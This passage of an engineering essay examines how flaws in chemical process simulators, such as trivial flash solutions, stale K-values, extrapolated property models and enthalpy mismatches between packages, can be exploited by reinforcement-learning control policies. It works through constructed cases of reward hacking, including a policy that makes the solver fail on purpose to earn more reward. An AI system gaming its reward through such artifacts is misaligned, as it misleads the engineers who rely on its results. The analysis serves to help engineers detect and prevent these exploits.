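A flash calculation that returns the trivial solution can help a policy that must prevent a second phase from forming. Suppose a policy cools a gas before it enters a compressor, and the reward penalizes both power use and liquid at the inlet. The power needed is roughly proportional to the absolute inlet temperature, so cooling the gas from 300 to 285 kelvin reduces it by about 5%. If liquid forms below 290 kelvin but the flash returns the trivial solution and reports no liquid, the policy reduces power use without incurring the liquid penalty.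 In a real plant, the droplets could damage the compressor.

A test for equal fugacities would not catch a false two-phase solution in which both phases are identical. *Validating Flash Calculations*, a tutorial for the Python library Thermo, flashes an eight-component natural gas at 353 kelvin and 385 bar. It finds two liquids whose fugacities agree to about three parts in ten million, but two identical liquids would also pass that test. The tutorial prints two densities, but both are the first liquid's, so the output cannot show whether the liquids' densities differ. A useful check also has to compare the densities or compositions of the two phases.

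### Missing phases

Equal fugacities also don't establish whether another phase should be present. At fixed temperature and pressure, the stable state is the one with the lowest Gibbs energy. Whitson and Michelsen consider mixtures of ethane and butane at 390 kelvin and 40 bar, which split into liquid and vapour when they contain between 25.0% and 39.9% ethane. A slight variation in composition lowers the Gibbs energy only between 30.5% and 33.7%. In the other four-fifths of the range, the mixture is metastable, so slight variations raise the energy although a full split lowers it. A flash that tests only slight variations would report a single phase there.

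Some flash calculations do not check for every phase. By default, NeqSim checks for gas and one liquid, which suits simple hydrocarbon systems. An example in the NeqSim guide, for a mixture of 70% methane, 20% heptane and 10% water, enables an extra check that typically finds gas, oil and water. Without it, the oil and water would have to share one liquid phase. If a reward function counted every mole of that liquid as oil, about a third of the reward would come from water.

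*Nonsmooth Modeling and Optimization of LNG Processes* (Barton, 2018) reports that the commercial simulator Aspen Plus had difficulty identifying the phases of a five-component hydrocarbon mixture at high pressure. The mixture shows retrograde condensation, in which liquid appears as the pressure falls. The comparison covers only one mixture and comes from a group that develops a rival method.

In the forum thread *Flowsheet fails to solve with COFE 2.6.0.31 update*, Henk asked why COFE, the flowsheet program of the COCO simulator, had raised no error when a flash of a pure compound gave the wrong phase. The reply explained that COFE recalculates the equilibrium at each unit outlet, normally from the pressure and the vapour fraction. This calculation can have several solutions, so COFE checks the resulting temperature. If the temperature is too far from the expected value, COFE switches to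 a backup flash at fixed temperature and pressure.

The backup cannot work reliably for a pure compound, because at a given pressure the compound boils at a single temperature, where it could be all liquid, all vapour or any mixture. In Henk's flowsheet, both outlet streams came out as liquid. The reply called a further check "a bit over the top" because it would need an extra enthalpy calculation. That is reasonable when an engineer can click on the stream and see the mistake, but nobody inspects the streams during training.

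### When a phase appears or vanishes

A liquid gives off no vapour until it reaches its boiling point, where vapour flow starts abruptly and the mixture's enthalpy begins to rise more steeply with temperature. Whitson and Michelsen note that a search for the temperature that matches a given enthalpy converges poorly near this change in slope.

Another problem in dynamic models is that the number of equations and unknowns can change with the number of phases. Thery and colleagues avoid this by giving each phase an extra variable, which is zero while the phase exists and positive when it does not, so the same equations apply throughout. The vapour flow still jumps at the boiling point, so their integrator locates the jump, recalculates the starting values and shortens the next step.

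The jump itself is real, and a policy can legitimately account for it. An artifact can arise when the simulator keeps reporting properties for a phase that has disappeared. Suppose less heating cools the equimolar feed by about 10 kelvin and lowers its K-values from 2 and 0.5 to 1.4 and 0.35. The sum of Kᵢzᵢ is now 0.875. Because this sum is below one, the feed is all liquid.

Whitson and Michelsen describe the usual treatment during the iteration, which is to set β to zero and compute a hypothetical vapour from the products Kᵢzᵢ, scaled to add up to one. In the example, this vapour contains 0.7/0.875, or 80%, of the light component. If the simulator returned that composition and the reward depended on vapour purity alone, cutting the heat would raise the computed purity from 66.7% to 80% just as the vapour disappeared. Rewarding the amount of light component in the vapour removes this incentive,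 because that amount is zero when there is no vapour.

### Old K-values as the final answer

A fallback value can create an error that yields more reward. Suppose that after the same cut in heating, the flash fails to converge and the simulator continues with the last K-values that worked, 2 and 0.5. It reports the same result as before, half vapour with a purity of 66.7%, although the feed is now all liquid. With a feed of 100 moles per second and a heat of vaporization of 35 kilojoules per mole, producing that vapour would take 1.75 megawatts that the heater is not supplying. A reward that rises with vapour production and falls with heat use would favour a policy that makes the flash fail.

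How long the false vapour lasts depends on the energy balance. If the simulator computes the outlet streams without tracking the energy stored in the drum, the policy can collect the reward for as long as the flash keeps failing. If it does track the energy, the departing vapour removes its heat of vaporization from the liquid. For 20,000 moles of liquid with a heat capacity of 150 joules per mole per kelvin, the temperature would fall by more than half a kelvin per second, and the policy would have to restore the heat later. But the same flash may compute the temperature from the energy, and if it fails, the reported temperature may stay constant and hide the heat loss.

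This exploit is a constructed example that differs from the documented behaviour of named simulators. In the forum thread *TEA's pseudo properties & cubic EOS*, the developer Daniel wrote that DWSIM, an open-source simulator, threw an exception when the equation of state had no density for the requested phase. The exception stopped the flash, and he was planning a workaround. COCO's property package, TEA, returned substitute properties instead. COFE's backup flash runs a new calculation rather than reusing old K-values.

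The most likely place for the stale values is therefore the code that connects a simulator to a learning algorithm. A programmer whose training runs keep crashing might catch the exception and carry on with the last valid result. (What reward a failed step should receive is a separate decision.)

Old K-values are useful starting guesses because the flash calculation then corrects them and tests the result. The error arises only when the simulator skips that correction or stops it early.

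### Densities for a phase that does not exist

TEA's substitute properties address a weakness in the equation of state. At a given temperature, pressure and composition, the Peng–Robinson equation has either one or three solutions for the density. If there are three, the highest is the liquid's and the lowest is the vapour's. If there is only one, both phases are given the same density. Their fugacities then become more alike, the K-values move towards one, and the flash may end at the trivial solution. This can happen during the iteration even when the correct answer has two phases, because the trial temperatures and compositions may be far from the final ones.

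In 1984, Mathias, Boston and Watanasiri proposed replacing the missing density with an extrapolated one, often called a pseudo-density. Barton gives the rule for deciding when to do so. The program accepts a density ρ from the equation of state only if

∂P/∂ρ > 0.1RT

at constant temperature, where R is the gas constant. In an ideal gas, this slope equals RT, so the rule rejects states in which pressure rises less than a tenth as fast with density. A liquid density must also exceed the density at the mechanical critical point, where the equation's liquid and vapour solutions merge. Watson and Barton later developed a version of the extrapolation for solvers that can handle kinks.

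Barton's example is a natural gas with 91.6% methane at 5.5 megapascals and 295.15 kelvin. Without extrapolation, a flash at that temperature and pressure gave the trivial solution, with a density of 2.6 kilomoles per cubic metre in both phases. With extrapolation, the liquid density was 6.1 and the vapour density 2.6. An adiabatic flash, which must find the temperature from an energy balance, had no solution without extrapolation. With extrapolation, it gave the same two densities.

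A gas this rich in methane does not condense at 22 °C, so the pipe contains no liquid with a density of 6.1. The extrapolated density keeps the two computed phases distinct long enough for the flash to establish that only vapour is present. In his MIT doctoral thesis, Watson (2018) found that improved flash algorithms became reliable enough for realistic gas-liquefaction models only after he added this kind of extrapolation.

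The substitute values should disappear by the time the flash converges, but they can remain if it stops early. In *Reliable Extrapolation of Equation of State Thermodynamic Properties*, Bluck, Xu and colleagues tested their pseudo-density method across a range of pressures and temperatures. It needed fewer than five Newton iterations on average and up to ten near the critical point. In those cases, it first reached an "artificial equilibrium" within five iterations, with a pseudo-density still in use, and usually needed a few more to reach the true one. A simulator that allowed only five iterations could return the artificial result.

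*Pseudo-Extrapolation Algorithm for General Equation of State Model* (2011) describes a method that returns every phase with a non-zero flow to the original equation of state by the time the calculation converges. The method does not guarantee this for calculations that have not converged or for phases with zero flow. Extrapolation may also affect more than a single flash. According to Stateva and Tsvetkov (1992), in *Influence of Thermophysical Properties Extrapolation, in the Course of Iterative Calculations*, the choice of extrapolation considerably affects the accuracy and convergence of the larger simulation.

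Suppose a storage model used Barton's value of 6.1 kilomoles per cubic metre as the liquid density of what is really gas. It would calculate that 1,000 kilomoles fit into 164 cubic metres, when the gas needs 385. A policy rewarded for storing product could then put in 2.3 times as much as the vessel can hold. This is again a constructed case, and a simulator that checks whether the liquid exists would prevent the error.

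### Stability tests and reformulated flashes

At fixed temperature and pressure, a stability test checks whether a new phase would lower the Gibbs energy. Whitson and Michelsen call such a test, followed by a flash that lowers the Gibbs energy at every iteration, the only certain way to find a non-trivial solution. In practice, the test starts from a limited set of trial compositions and can miss a phase if none of them converges to it. NeqSim offers extra trials because the standard starting values can converge to trivial solutions near the critical region.

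NeqSim's guide estimates that checking for additional liquids makes a flash take two to three times as long, and that the enhanced check makes it take three to five times as long. If flashes take up 80% of a 24-hour training run, a fourfold increase in flash time stretches the run to about 82 hours. Daniel had programmed Michelsen's stability methods for DWSIM but left them unused because they were very slow.

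NeqSim's enhanced check also rejects results in which both phases have nearly the same composition, which should catch many trivial solutions. Near a critical point, however, real phases are also nearly identical, so a filter strict enough to remove every false split may remove some real ones.

The negative flash lets the vapour fraction β go below zero or above one. For K-values of 1.4 and 0.35, the Rachford–Rice equation gives β = −0.48, which means that the feed is all liquid. The hypothetical vapour is 86.7% light component. Allowing such values of β makes the computed properties vary smoothly across the phase boundary, which helps a search for temperature. The simulator must still set the negative vapour flow to zero before it calculates a reward.

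The method works only while β stays between 1/(1 − Kmax) and 1/(1 − Kmin), here −2.5 and 1.54, and it has no non-trivial solution beyond a certain pressure. Outside the two-phase region, its solution is a saddle point of the Gibbs energy, so a program cannot guide the iteration to it by requiring the energy to fall, and convergence depends more on the starting values.

Whitson and Michelsen demonstrate this with a seven-component gas at 230 kelvin, which is a single phase above about 80 bar. Starting from Wilson's K-values, the negative flash reached the trivial solution between roughly 102 and 123 bar, although another solution existed. It found that other solution at 120 and 122.5 bar when each flash started from the converged K-values at a nearby pressure. In Thery and colleagues' simulations, however, reusing earlier results kept later flashes at the trivial solution. Reusing results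 thus tends to preserve the solution the simulator already has, whether it is true or false.

Whitson and Michelsen warn that acceleration makes trivial solutions more likely, but Rijkers found none with the accelerated method in his first set of tests. The two are compatible because the warning concerns the negative flash, where the Gibbs energy cannot be used to detect a bad step.

Nonsmooth formulations keep β within its physical limits without switching equations. Barton replaces the Rachford–Rice equation with

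mid{β, −h(β), β − 1} = 0

where mid selects the middle of the three values. For the K-values 1.4 and 0.35, β = 0 gives the values 0, 0.125 and −1. The middle one is zero, so the equation correctly returns an all-liquid feed. For 2 and 0.5, it gives β = 0.5 as before. Barton says that a similar formulation works for dynamic simulations of evaporators and columns. The solver needs a generalized form of derivative at the kinks. The formula chooses the right phases only if the K-values are right, which is why Watson still needed density extrapolation.

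Thery and colleagues also had to solve an additional optimization problem at every integration step before the mixture reached the two-liquid region, to look for a non-trivial solution. Once they found one, their dynamic model could follow the phase changes by itself. As the mixture returned to a single liquid, the number of iterations rose to as many as 1,000 before the model returned to the trivial solution. A training run that capped the iterations would probably fail at that point.

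*The Paradigm Shift Toward AI-Native Process Simulation* (Medeiros and Spogis, 2026) describes a neural-network convergence aid for DWSIM 10 with three levels. The first supplies starting estimates to the standard algorithm. The second uses the network only when that algorithm fails. The third combines starting estimates with approximate fallback solutions for cases that still do not converge, so the simulation can continue.

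The first level adds little risk, because the standard algorithm must still meet its own tolerance. A fallback solution has not passed that test, and a policy could learn to seek conditions where the network's error increases its reward. Medeiros and Spogis give no accuracy figures for the fallback solutions and do not say whether DWSIM marks them in its results. Until such figures exist, it is safer during training to use the network only for starting estimates and to log every flash that fails.

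## Property models used outside their fitted range

A flash calculation can converge to the stable solution of its equations and still predict a mixture that doesn't exist, because its property formulas may be wrong outside the range of the measurements used to fit them. A tighter tolerance or a shorter step won't correct this model error.

### What a property package contains

Packages obtain K-values in two main ways. An equation of state such as Peng–Robinson can supply the fugacities, enthalpies and densities of both phases. An activity-coefficient method uses an equation of state only for the vapour. For the liquid it starts from each pure component's vapour pressure, Pᵢˢᵃᵗ, and multiplies it by an activity coefficient γᵢ, which corrects for the effect of unlike neighbouring molecules. At low pressure the result is

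Kᵢ = γᵢ Pᵢˢᵃᵗ / P

The choice of property model matters for the methanol–water drum in the opening section. AspenTech's manual *Aspen Physical Property System* (2020) warns that the simpler equations of state, including Peng–Robinson, cannot represent highly non-ideal mixtures such as alcohol and water. It recommends activity coefficient models for these mixtures at low pressure.

A common activity-coefficient model is NRTL, the non-random two-liquid model. For a binary mixture it gives

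ln γ₁ = x₂² [ τ₂₁G₂₁² / (x₁ + x₂G₂₁)² + τ₁₂G₁₂ / (x₂ + x₁G₁₂)² ]

with Gᵢⱼ = exp(−cτᵢⱼ). The two τ values are binary interaction parameters, which usually vary with temperature, and c is a further constant for the pair. If nobody has measured a mixture, UNIFAC can estimate its activity coefficients from the structural groups in the molecules.

The package also needs data on each pure component. A databank holds data such as transition temperatures, enthalpies of formation and coefficients for vapour pressure and viscosity (Fermeglia, *Process Simulation*, 2021).

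Engineers fit parameters by minimizing the weighted sum of squared differences between calculated and measured properties. Parameters that reproduce phase compositions may still give poor enthalpies. Van Peursem, Xu and colleagues, in *A System for Thermophysical Data Analysis and Optimization*, therefore describe a tool that can fit phase-equilibrium, enthalpy and density data together.

Packages usually record the fitted range as a minimum and maximum temperature for each correlation. The limits can differ between properties of one substance. For example, F-Chart Software's *H2O* gives 200 to 6,000 kelvin for steam's thermodynamic properties but 245 to 3,500 kelvin for its transport properties.

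A property model can be inaccurate even within its recorded range. TLK-Thermo lists a simple model of water vapour, with a constant heat capacity of 1,863 joules per kilogram per kelvin, as valid from 1 to 4,000 kelvin. At 1,000 kelvin the heat capacity of steam is about 2,290, so the model's value is 19% too low, but a program that checked only the temperature limits would not raise a warning.

### A vapour pressure that is too high

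The Antoine equation gives vapour pressure as

log₁₀ P = A − B / (T + C)

One widely published set of constants for ethanol is A = 8.20417, B = 1642.89 and C = 230.3, with T in °C and P in millimetres of mercury. Its stated range is −57 to 80 °C. The table compares the pressures calculated from these constants, converted to kilopascals, with handbook values.

| Temperature | Reference | Antoine equation | Error |
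|---|---|---|---|
| 63.5 °C | 53.3 kPa | 54.6 kPa | +2.4% |
| 78.4 °C | 101.3 kPa | 101.6 kPa | +0.3% |
| 97.5 °C | 203 kPa | 208 kPa | +2.4% |
| 126.0 °C | 507 kPa | 523 kPa | +3.1% |
| 151.8 °C | 1,013 kPa | 1,070 kPa | +5.6% |
| 183.0 °C | 2,027 kPa | 2,260 kPa | +11.5% |

At 17 degrees above the 80 °C limit, the error is no larger than at 63.5 °C, and some of each error is probably scatter in the handbook data. By 183 °C, however, the equation is clearly wrong. A second set of constants, for 77 to 243 °C, stays within 3.5% of the same data.

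A distillation column compounds a 5.6% error in vapour pressure from stage to stage. When all the condensed vapour is returned to the column, N ideal stages multiply the ratio of light to heavy component by αᴺ, where α is the ratio of their K-values. Suppose a hypothetical 20-stage column separates ethanol from a slightly less volatile component, with a true α of 1.5 and equal impurity at both ends. Its products are 98.3% pure. If ethanol's vapour pressure is 5.6% too high in the simulator and everything else is right, α becomes 1.584 and the computed purity is 99.0%. A policy rewarded for meeting a 99% specification would then receive the reward for product that misses it.

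The policy can also change the size of the error. Raising the column pressure raises its temperature, and for the same 20 stages the model overstates the separation factor αᴺ threefold at 152 °C and almost ninefold at 183 °C. In many mixtures the true α falls as the temperature rises, so the simulator could show separation improving when it would actually get worse. If higher pressure also increases the reward in another way, such as by making the condenser cheaper to cool, the policy would be penalized too little for the lost purity.

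Switching to the high-temperature constants removes most of this error but introduces a small jump. At ethanol's normal boiling point, the two sets differ by 0.13%. The difference hardly affects purity, but a solver that relies on smooth derivatives may have trouble if it repeatedly crosses the switch point.

### Heat that is too cheap near the critical point

For heat capacity, many programs use the Shomate equation:

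Cp = A + Bt + Ct² + Dt³ + E/t²

where t is the temperature in kelvin divided by 1,000. IDAES's *NIST Webbook (NIST)* documents its use for ideal gases in IDAES, an open-source process-modelling platform. NIST, the United States standards institute, also publishes coefficients for liquid water between 298 and 500 kelvin: A = −203.606, B = 1523.29, C = −3196.413, D = 2474.455 and E = 3.855326.

The polynomial is very accurate inside its fitted range, giving 76.0 joules per mole per kelvin at 373 kelvin, where the reference value is 75.9. At 550 kelvin it gives 92, and steam tables give about 94. At 600 kelvin it gives 105, which is 17% below the tables' value of about 126. At 640 kelvin, just below water's critical temperature of 647, it gives 120, but the true value is above 400.

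Heat capacity rises without limit at the critical point, and a polynomial cannot reproduce this rise. Near-cancellation between the polynomial's terms adds to the error. At 600 kelvin, individual terms as large as 1,151 add up to 105.

The effect on a reward depends on the temperature at which the policy operates. The polynomial underestimates the heat needed to warm saturated liquid water from 500 to 600 kelvin by only about 3%, because most of the error lies near 600 kelvin. But for a stream of 100 moles per second close to that temperature, a 10-kelvin rise takes about 126 kilowatts, and the polynomial gives 105. A policy penalized for heat use would therefore be penalized too little for the last few degrees and run hotter than it should.

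Distance from the fitted range is a poor guide to the error. NIST's Shomate coefficients for steam start at 500 kelvin, but the physics of an ideal gas doesn't change between there and 298 kelvin, where they still match the reference heat capacity of 33.59 J/(mol·K) to within 0.01%.

According to AspenTech's manual, the equations of state used in engineering cannot yet model critical phenomena accurately. Several of its methods also calculate liquid density from a separate correlation, because the equation of state predicts it poorly. Above the critical point, vapour and liquid should be the same fluid, but these methods give that fluid a different density depending on whether it is labelled vapour or liquid. The manual calls this a minor inconsistency. If the two densities differed by 5%, a policy rewarded for product volume could increase its reward by about 5% by keeping the fluid under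 the label with the lower density.

### Liquids that separate only in the model

The activity-coefficient model can also produce false phase splits. A stability test will confirm such a split, because the split is the stable solution of the model's equations.

Bollas, Mitsos and Barton, in *What Is the Number of Phases Predicted by Local Composition Models*, discuss how NRTL and its relatives Wilson and UNIQUAC often predict more liquid phases than experiments show. The models can also misrepresent azeotropes, mixtures whose vapour and liquid have the same composition, which simple distillation cannot separate further. If the liquid at the azeotrope splits in two, a plant can get past it with a decanter, a settling tank that draws off each liquid separately. If the model predicts a false split, the policy can use a decanter in simulation to reach a purity that the real plant can't reach that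 way.

Bollas and colleagues trace much of the problem to how engineers fit the parameters. A common method requires each component to have equal activity, xᵢγᵢ, in the two measured liquids. NRTL can satisfy that condition at several pairs of compositions, and the measured pair may not be the stable one. They propose a nested optimization in which the outer problem minimizes the misfit to the data, and the inner problem minimizes the Gibbs energy and limits the number of phases to the number observed. They treat extrapolation beyond the measured range as a separate problem. They also note that parameters that fit at one temperature are of limited use because temperature varies while a process operates.

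Extrapolation alone can create a false liquid phase. In a simple activity model with ln γ₁ = Ax₂² and ln γ₂ = Ax₁², the liquid can split in two when A exceeds 2. In a constructed example, data between 330 and 370 kelvin fit A = 600/T, which falls from 1.82 to 1.62 over that range. Extrapolated to colder temperatures, A reaches 2 at 300 kelvin, and at 290 kelvin the model predicts two liquids containing 34% and 66% of component 1. The true A in this example levels off at 1.9, so the real liquid never splits. In the simulator, a policy that controls a cooler and a decanter could still turn a 50% feed into a 66% product without any boiling.

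Property models also have a fitted composition range, though packages record it less often than the temperature range. DDBST's *Aspen Plus, PRO/II, UniSim and Simulis Interface 2026* (2026) gives the example of a column that makes nearly pure acetone, where the correct separation factor at the pure end is close to 1.16. It reports that Wilson and NRTL parameter sets in Aspen Plus would give very unrealistic results there, although they may be adequate in other situations. DDBST sells property data and so has an interest in finding such faults, but a simple calculation supports the concern. Going from 99% to 99.9% purity takes about 16 ideal stages with a factor of 1.16, but only about nine with a factor of 1.30. A reward for the last fraction of a percent of purity therefore depends on property values in a small part of the composition range.

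### Interaction parameters that nobody has fitted

A property package may have no interaction parameters for some pairs of components. AspenTech advertises a database of 37,000 components with more than five million data points and interaction parameters. Those components form 684 million pairs, so even if every entry were a parameter for a different pair, five million would cover less than 1% of them. Most of these pairs will never be used together in a plant, but a new process can easily include one that nobody has measured.

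Missing parameters often default to zero. In NRTL, setting both τ values to zero makes every activity coefficient equal to one, so the mixture becomes ideal. For example, ethanol and water at atmospheric pressure form an azeotrope at about 89% ethanol, which an ordinary column cannot pass. With the parameters at zero, the azeotrope disappears. Ethanol is then about 2.3 times as volatile as water at every composition, and six more ideal stages would take the product from 89% to 99.9%.

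A chemical engineer would recognize 99.9% ethanol from a simple ethanol–water column as an error. With a less familiar pair of chemicals, the same error could be mistaken for the result of a well-trained policy. A Peng–Robinson model with its binary interaction parameters set to zero still treats the mixture as non-ideal, but it estimates the attraction between unlike molecules with a standard rule that isn't fitted to data for that pair.

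Before training, an engineer can easily list every pair of components in the flowsheet and mark those without fitted parameters. The engineer can then estimate the missing parameters or take measurements for the pairs that affect the reward.

### Energy from a mismatch

Enthalpy errors become more serious when two parts of a simulation disagree. Absolute enthalpy has no physical meaning, so each program uses a chosen reference state. AspenTech uses the elements at 298.15 kelvin and one atmosphere, and warns that its absolute values may differ from those of other programs, though the differences between states should be similar. AVEVA's *Correlation 25* (2024) explains that the company's process simulator integrates heat capacity to get enthalpy and that the integration constant cancels out of the calculations.

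A constant offset between two packages' enthalpies cancels around a loop, but a disagreement about the heat needed to move between two states does not. In a hypothetical loop, a heater warms a stream by 100 kelvin and an exchanger cools it back, recovering the heat for use elsewhere. The heater's property package calculates that the warming takes 7.5 kilojoules per mole, while the exchanger's package calculates that the cooling releases 8.0. The units pass each other only temperature, pressure and composition, so each unit's energy balance closes by its own method. At 100 moles per second, the mismatch of 0.5 kilojoules per mole creates 50 kilowatts of heat that no source supplied, or 1,200 kilowatt-hours a day. A policy that controls the circulation pump can double this gain by doubling the flow.

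Half a kilojoule is a realistic disagreement. In the forum thread *Water properties Aspen Plus are off* (Luuk21), a user reports that the heat capacity of liquid water runs from 4.0 to 4.5 kJ/(kg·K) between 0 and 100 °C, where about 4.2 is right. The errors are −5% and +7% at the extremes and partly cancel over the full range. A 7% disagreement would be enough for a policy to exploit in the loop above.

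A policy could also exploit inconsistent treatment of the heat of mixing. Ethanol and water release up to about 0.8 kilojoules per mole when they mix at 25 °C, and separating them again takes the same amount. Some models omit this heat, including the simplified fluid model for distillation in *A Machine Learning-Fueled Modelfluid for Flowsheet Optimization* (Bubel, Seidel and Bortz, 2025). Omitting it throughout the flowsheet does not create an exploitable mismatch. But if the mixer used a package that includes the heat of mixing and the column used one that omits it, a policy could gain the heat on every pass without having to supply it again for the separation.

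Using one enthalpy method for the whole flowsheet removes the exploit. If that is impractical, an energy audit of the whole loop that uses a single method for every stream will show the surplus energy. Passing enthalpy instead of temperature between units would conserve energy, but the temperature would jump where the packages meet. For liquid water, a difference of half a kilojoule per mole causes a jump of about 7 kelvin, enough for an exchanger to move heat from a colder stream to a hotter one.

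### What the simulator does at the limit

A process simulator would be nearly unusable if it stopped every time a property left its range. Gummadi, Kirchner and Sen (2007), of the simulator company SimSci-Esscor, explain in *Limitations of Thermodynamics Approximations in Process Simulation* that a program must remain continuous across pressure, temperature and composition. An approximate value may be a reasonable step in an iterative calculation. Simulators therefore routinely use linear extrapolation, scaling and local curve fits, which can also produce "bad numbers which may be unacceptable".

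The Python library Thermo shows the range of choices. Its developer, Bell, gives each correlation a minimum and maximum temperature and lets the user choose what happens beyond them. The library can hold the property at its value at the limit (clamping), continue in a straight line, fit an Antoine-type curve to the value and slope at the limit, or keep using the original formula. These choices give very different results for ethanol at 126 °C, 46 degrees above the limit of the low-temperature constants:

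| Rule beyond 80 °C | Vapour pressure at 126 °C | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value | 507 kPa | – |
| Original equation continued | 523 kPa | +3% |
| Antoine-type curve matched at the limit | 536 kPa | +6% |
| Straight line | 304 kPa | −40% |
| Clamp | 108 kPa | −79% |

Suppose a policy heats a reaction in a closed vessel of ethanol. The reward rises with the reaction rate, and a penalty applies above 350 kilopascals. The real vessel reaches that pressure at about 114 °C. With the straight line, the penalty doesn't start until 137 °C, when the true pressure is nearly 700 kilopascals. With the clamp, the penalty never starts, so the policy loses its only signal that the vessel is in danger and can heat it as far as the heater allows.

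The best rule for extrapolating depends on the property. Clamping the heat capacity of steam over a modest temperature range causes little error, because the property varies slowly. Continuing the original formula works well for ethanol's vapour pressure but badly for the heat capacity of liquid water near 640 kelvin. An engineer therefore has to choose a rule for each property, and should check which direction of error would raise the reward.

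A warning changes the incentive only if the training program reads it. Bell's library also runs basic sanity checks and returns no value if a result is unreasonable. A vapour pressure that is 40% too low could easily pass these checks, since it is positive and ordinary in size. If the checks reject the value, the simulation step may fail, and the incentive then depends on the reward the training program assigns to failures.

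A range constraint acts on the policy directly. The training program can block actions that would take the simulation outside the fitted range, end the episode when it leaves the range, or subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the distance beyond the limit. Blocking is the most secure option when the program can predict the next state. The penalty lets the policy return to the range after a disturbance, but a large enough false reward can outweigh it.

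All three have drawbacks. Start-ups and emergencies often involve unusual temperatures and compositions, so a strict constraint keeps the policy from practising in the conditions where operators might most want help. The constraint also protects only the quantities it covers, so a temperature limit would not have prevented the error in the acetone column.

### Machine-learned property models

Recent machine-learned models reduce the problem of missing data. *Thermodynamically consistent machine learning model for excess Gibbs energy* (Hoffmann, Specht and colleagues, 2025) presents HANNA, a neural network that predicts the non-ideality of a liquid from molecular structure, temperature and composition. Its architecture enforces the Gibbs–Duhem equation, which links the activity coefficients in a mixture, so the predicted coefficients are always consistent with one another.

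HANNA predicted the split in 89% of unseen binary mixtures that separate into two liquids, compared with 74% for modified UNIFAC, the standard predictive model. These figures don't measure how often either model predicts a false split in a mixture that stays uniform, an error that a policy with a decanter is more likely to exploit. HANNA's training also penalizes sharp changes in the predicted energy to make the model more robust outside its data. The smoother predictions should help solvers converge, but they can still be wrong.

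A year later, Hoffmann, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) introduced COGNAC in *Learning atomic interactions for the thermodynamics of liquid mixtures*. It runs a neural network once for a given set of components and produces a parameter table for the ordinary modified UNIFAC equations, so the simulator needs no further network evaluations. Hoffmann and colleagues consider networks such as HANNA, which the simulator must evaluate at every step, too computationally demanding for this use.

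COGNAC's median errors on binary mixtures are 13–32% below HANNA's and 8–53% below those of modified UNIFAC, depending on the type of data. It also covers far more mixtures than modified UNIFAC, which can describe only half of the binary systems in the data set. A predicted parameter is usually a much better guess than zero. But when predictions fill every gap in the table, the engineer loses a useful warning about which pairs lack measurements.

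COGNAC's results on azeotropes matter more for product purity. It correctly identified the presence and type of azeotrope for 92.5% of 25,894 binary data points. On the subset that modified UNIFAC can describe, COGNAC and modified UNIFAC were almost equally accurate, at 92.8% and 92.1%. For ternary mixtures, COGNAC reached 83.2% and HANNA 64.7%. COGNAC did badly on the rare mixtures with two azeotropes at the same temperature, identifying 2 of 58, while modified UNIFAC identified 28 and HANNA 36. A control policy usually deals with only one mixture, so the model with the best average accuracy may not be the best one for that policy.

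In the binary tests, Hoffmann and colleagues held out entire mixtures, a demanding test of whether COGNAC extends to new chemistry. These tests do not isolate how the error grows when a familiar mixture becomes hotter or colder than in any measurement, as can happen when a policy turns up a heater.

Simplifications in how a model uses learned property values can matter as much as the values themselves. Bubel and colleagues use predicted data in a model with activity coefficients that do not vary with temperature and a two-constant vapour-pressure equation anchored at one system pressure. They consider the constant activity coefficients acceptable for many distillation systems, and the assumption is sensible for comparing solvents at a fixed pressure. A dynamic simulation in which the policy changes the pressure would move away from the pressure at which the equation is anchored.

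### When extrapolation is justified

Engineers often extrapolate property models, usually without harm. The steam polynomial was accurate 200 kelvin below its range, and the ethanol equation was as accurate at 97.5 °C as at 63.5 °C. Property models also cause only a minority of the problems with separation equipment. *Fundamental Properties and Simulation Results* cites a compilation of case studies by the distillation specialist Henry Kister, in which about one problem in six came from the quality of the model and the rest came from mistakes in design, fabrication, installation or operation.

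The track record of extrapolated property models comes from plants that people designed and ran, mostly near conditions they knew. Refusing all extrapolation would be excessive, but evidence from normal operation is not enough to justify extrapolating to the unusual conditions that a trained policy may steer the process toward.

The best way to check a property model outside its fitted range is with a few reliable measurements at the temperatures, pressures and compositions the trained policy reaches. Without them, an engineer can look for a physical reason to expect errors, such as a nearby critical point, a possible second liquid phase or a strong change in hydrogen bonding. Agreement with a second model helps if that model has a different mathematical form and was fitted to separate data. Replaying the policy with a second property package extends this comparison to the whole plant.

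The accuracy a property model needs depends on the size of the claimed improvement. If the heat duty is uncertain by 3%, a policy's 10% cut in heat use is probably real, but a 2% cut could be due entirely to property error.

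## Rewards assigned when a simulation step fails

A learning algorithm needs a reward after every action, even when a flash does not converge or a property model returns no value. The simulator then produces no new state, so the code that connects it to the learning algorithm must handle the failure. Papers often do not report how this is done. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Synthesis*, Midgley (2020) connected the COCO simulator to an agent, a learning program that designed sequences of distillation columns. The published algorithm calculates the reward immediately after running the simulation and has no branch for a simulation that fails.

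A programmer has six main options, and each can teach the policy something unwanted:

| Response to a failed step | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|
| End the run with a penalty | To fail on purpose if the penalty is small, or to avoid hard-to-solve conditions if it is large |
| End the run without a penalty | To fail whenever continuing would cost more than it earns |
| Hold the last valid values | To reach a high reward and then make the solver fail |
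| Retry with looser tolerances | To seek conditions where the solver accepts larger errors |
| Discard the run | To ignore the risk of failure |
| Accept a result that carries warnings | To treat a doubtful result as a sound one |

### When failing pays

Suppose a run lasts 600 minutes and a policy loses 1 point of reward for each minute the plant operates. A policy that finishes the run loses 600 points. A policy that ends the run at minute 50 by making the solver fail loses only 150, including a 100-point penalty for the failure, so training favours the failure.

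The general condition compares the penalty with the reward the policy would have earned by continuing. Let rₜ be the reward in interval t, N the number of intervals in a full run and P the penalty. Most learning algorithms also use a discount factor γ, a number slightly below one that multiplies a reward once for every interval of delay. Failing at the start of interval k pays if

−P > rₖ + γrₖ₊₁ + γ²rₖ₊₂ + … + γᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻¹rₙ₋₁

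where the last term is the reward in the final interval, N − 1. Rewards earned before the failure are the same either way and drop out. With a constant running cost c, the condition becomes

P < c(1 − γᴺ⁻ᵏ) / (1 − γ)

or simply P < c(N − k) without discounting. In the example, 550 minutes remain at minute 50, so any penalty below 550 makes failing worthwhile. The discount factor changes this threshold considerably:

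| Discount factor per minute | Discounted cost of the last 550 minutes | Does a penalty of 100 deter failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 550 | No |
| 0.999 | 423 | No |
| 0.995 | 187 | No |
| 0.99 | 99.6 | Just |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995 to make the policy plan further ahead would also let it earn a higher return by failing. Discounting during training doesn't prevent the problem if the engineer later picks the best of several trained policies by total undiscounted reward, because a policy that fails totals −150 and one that keeps running totals −600.

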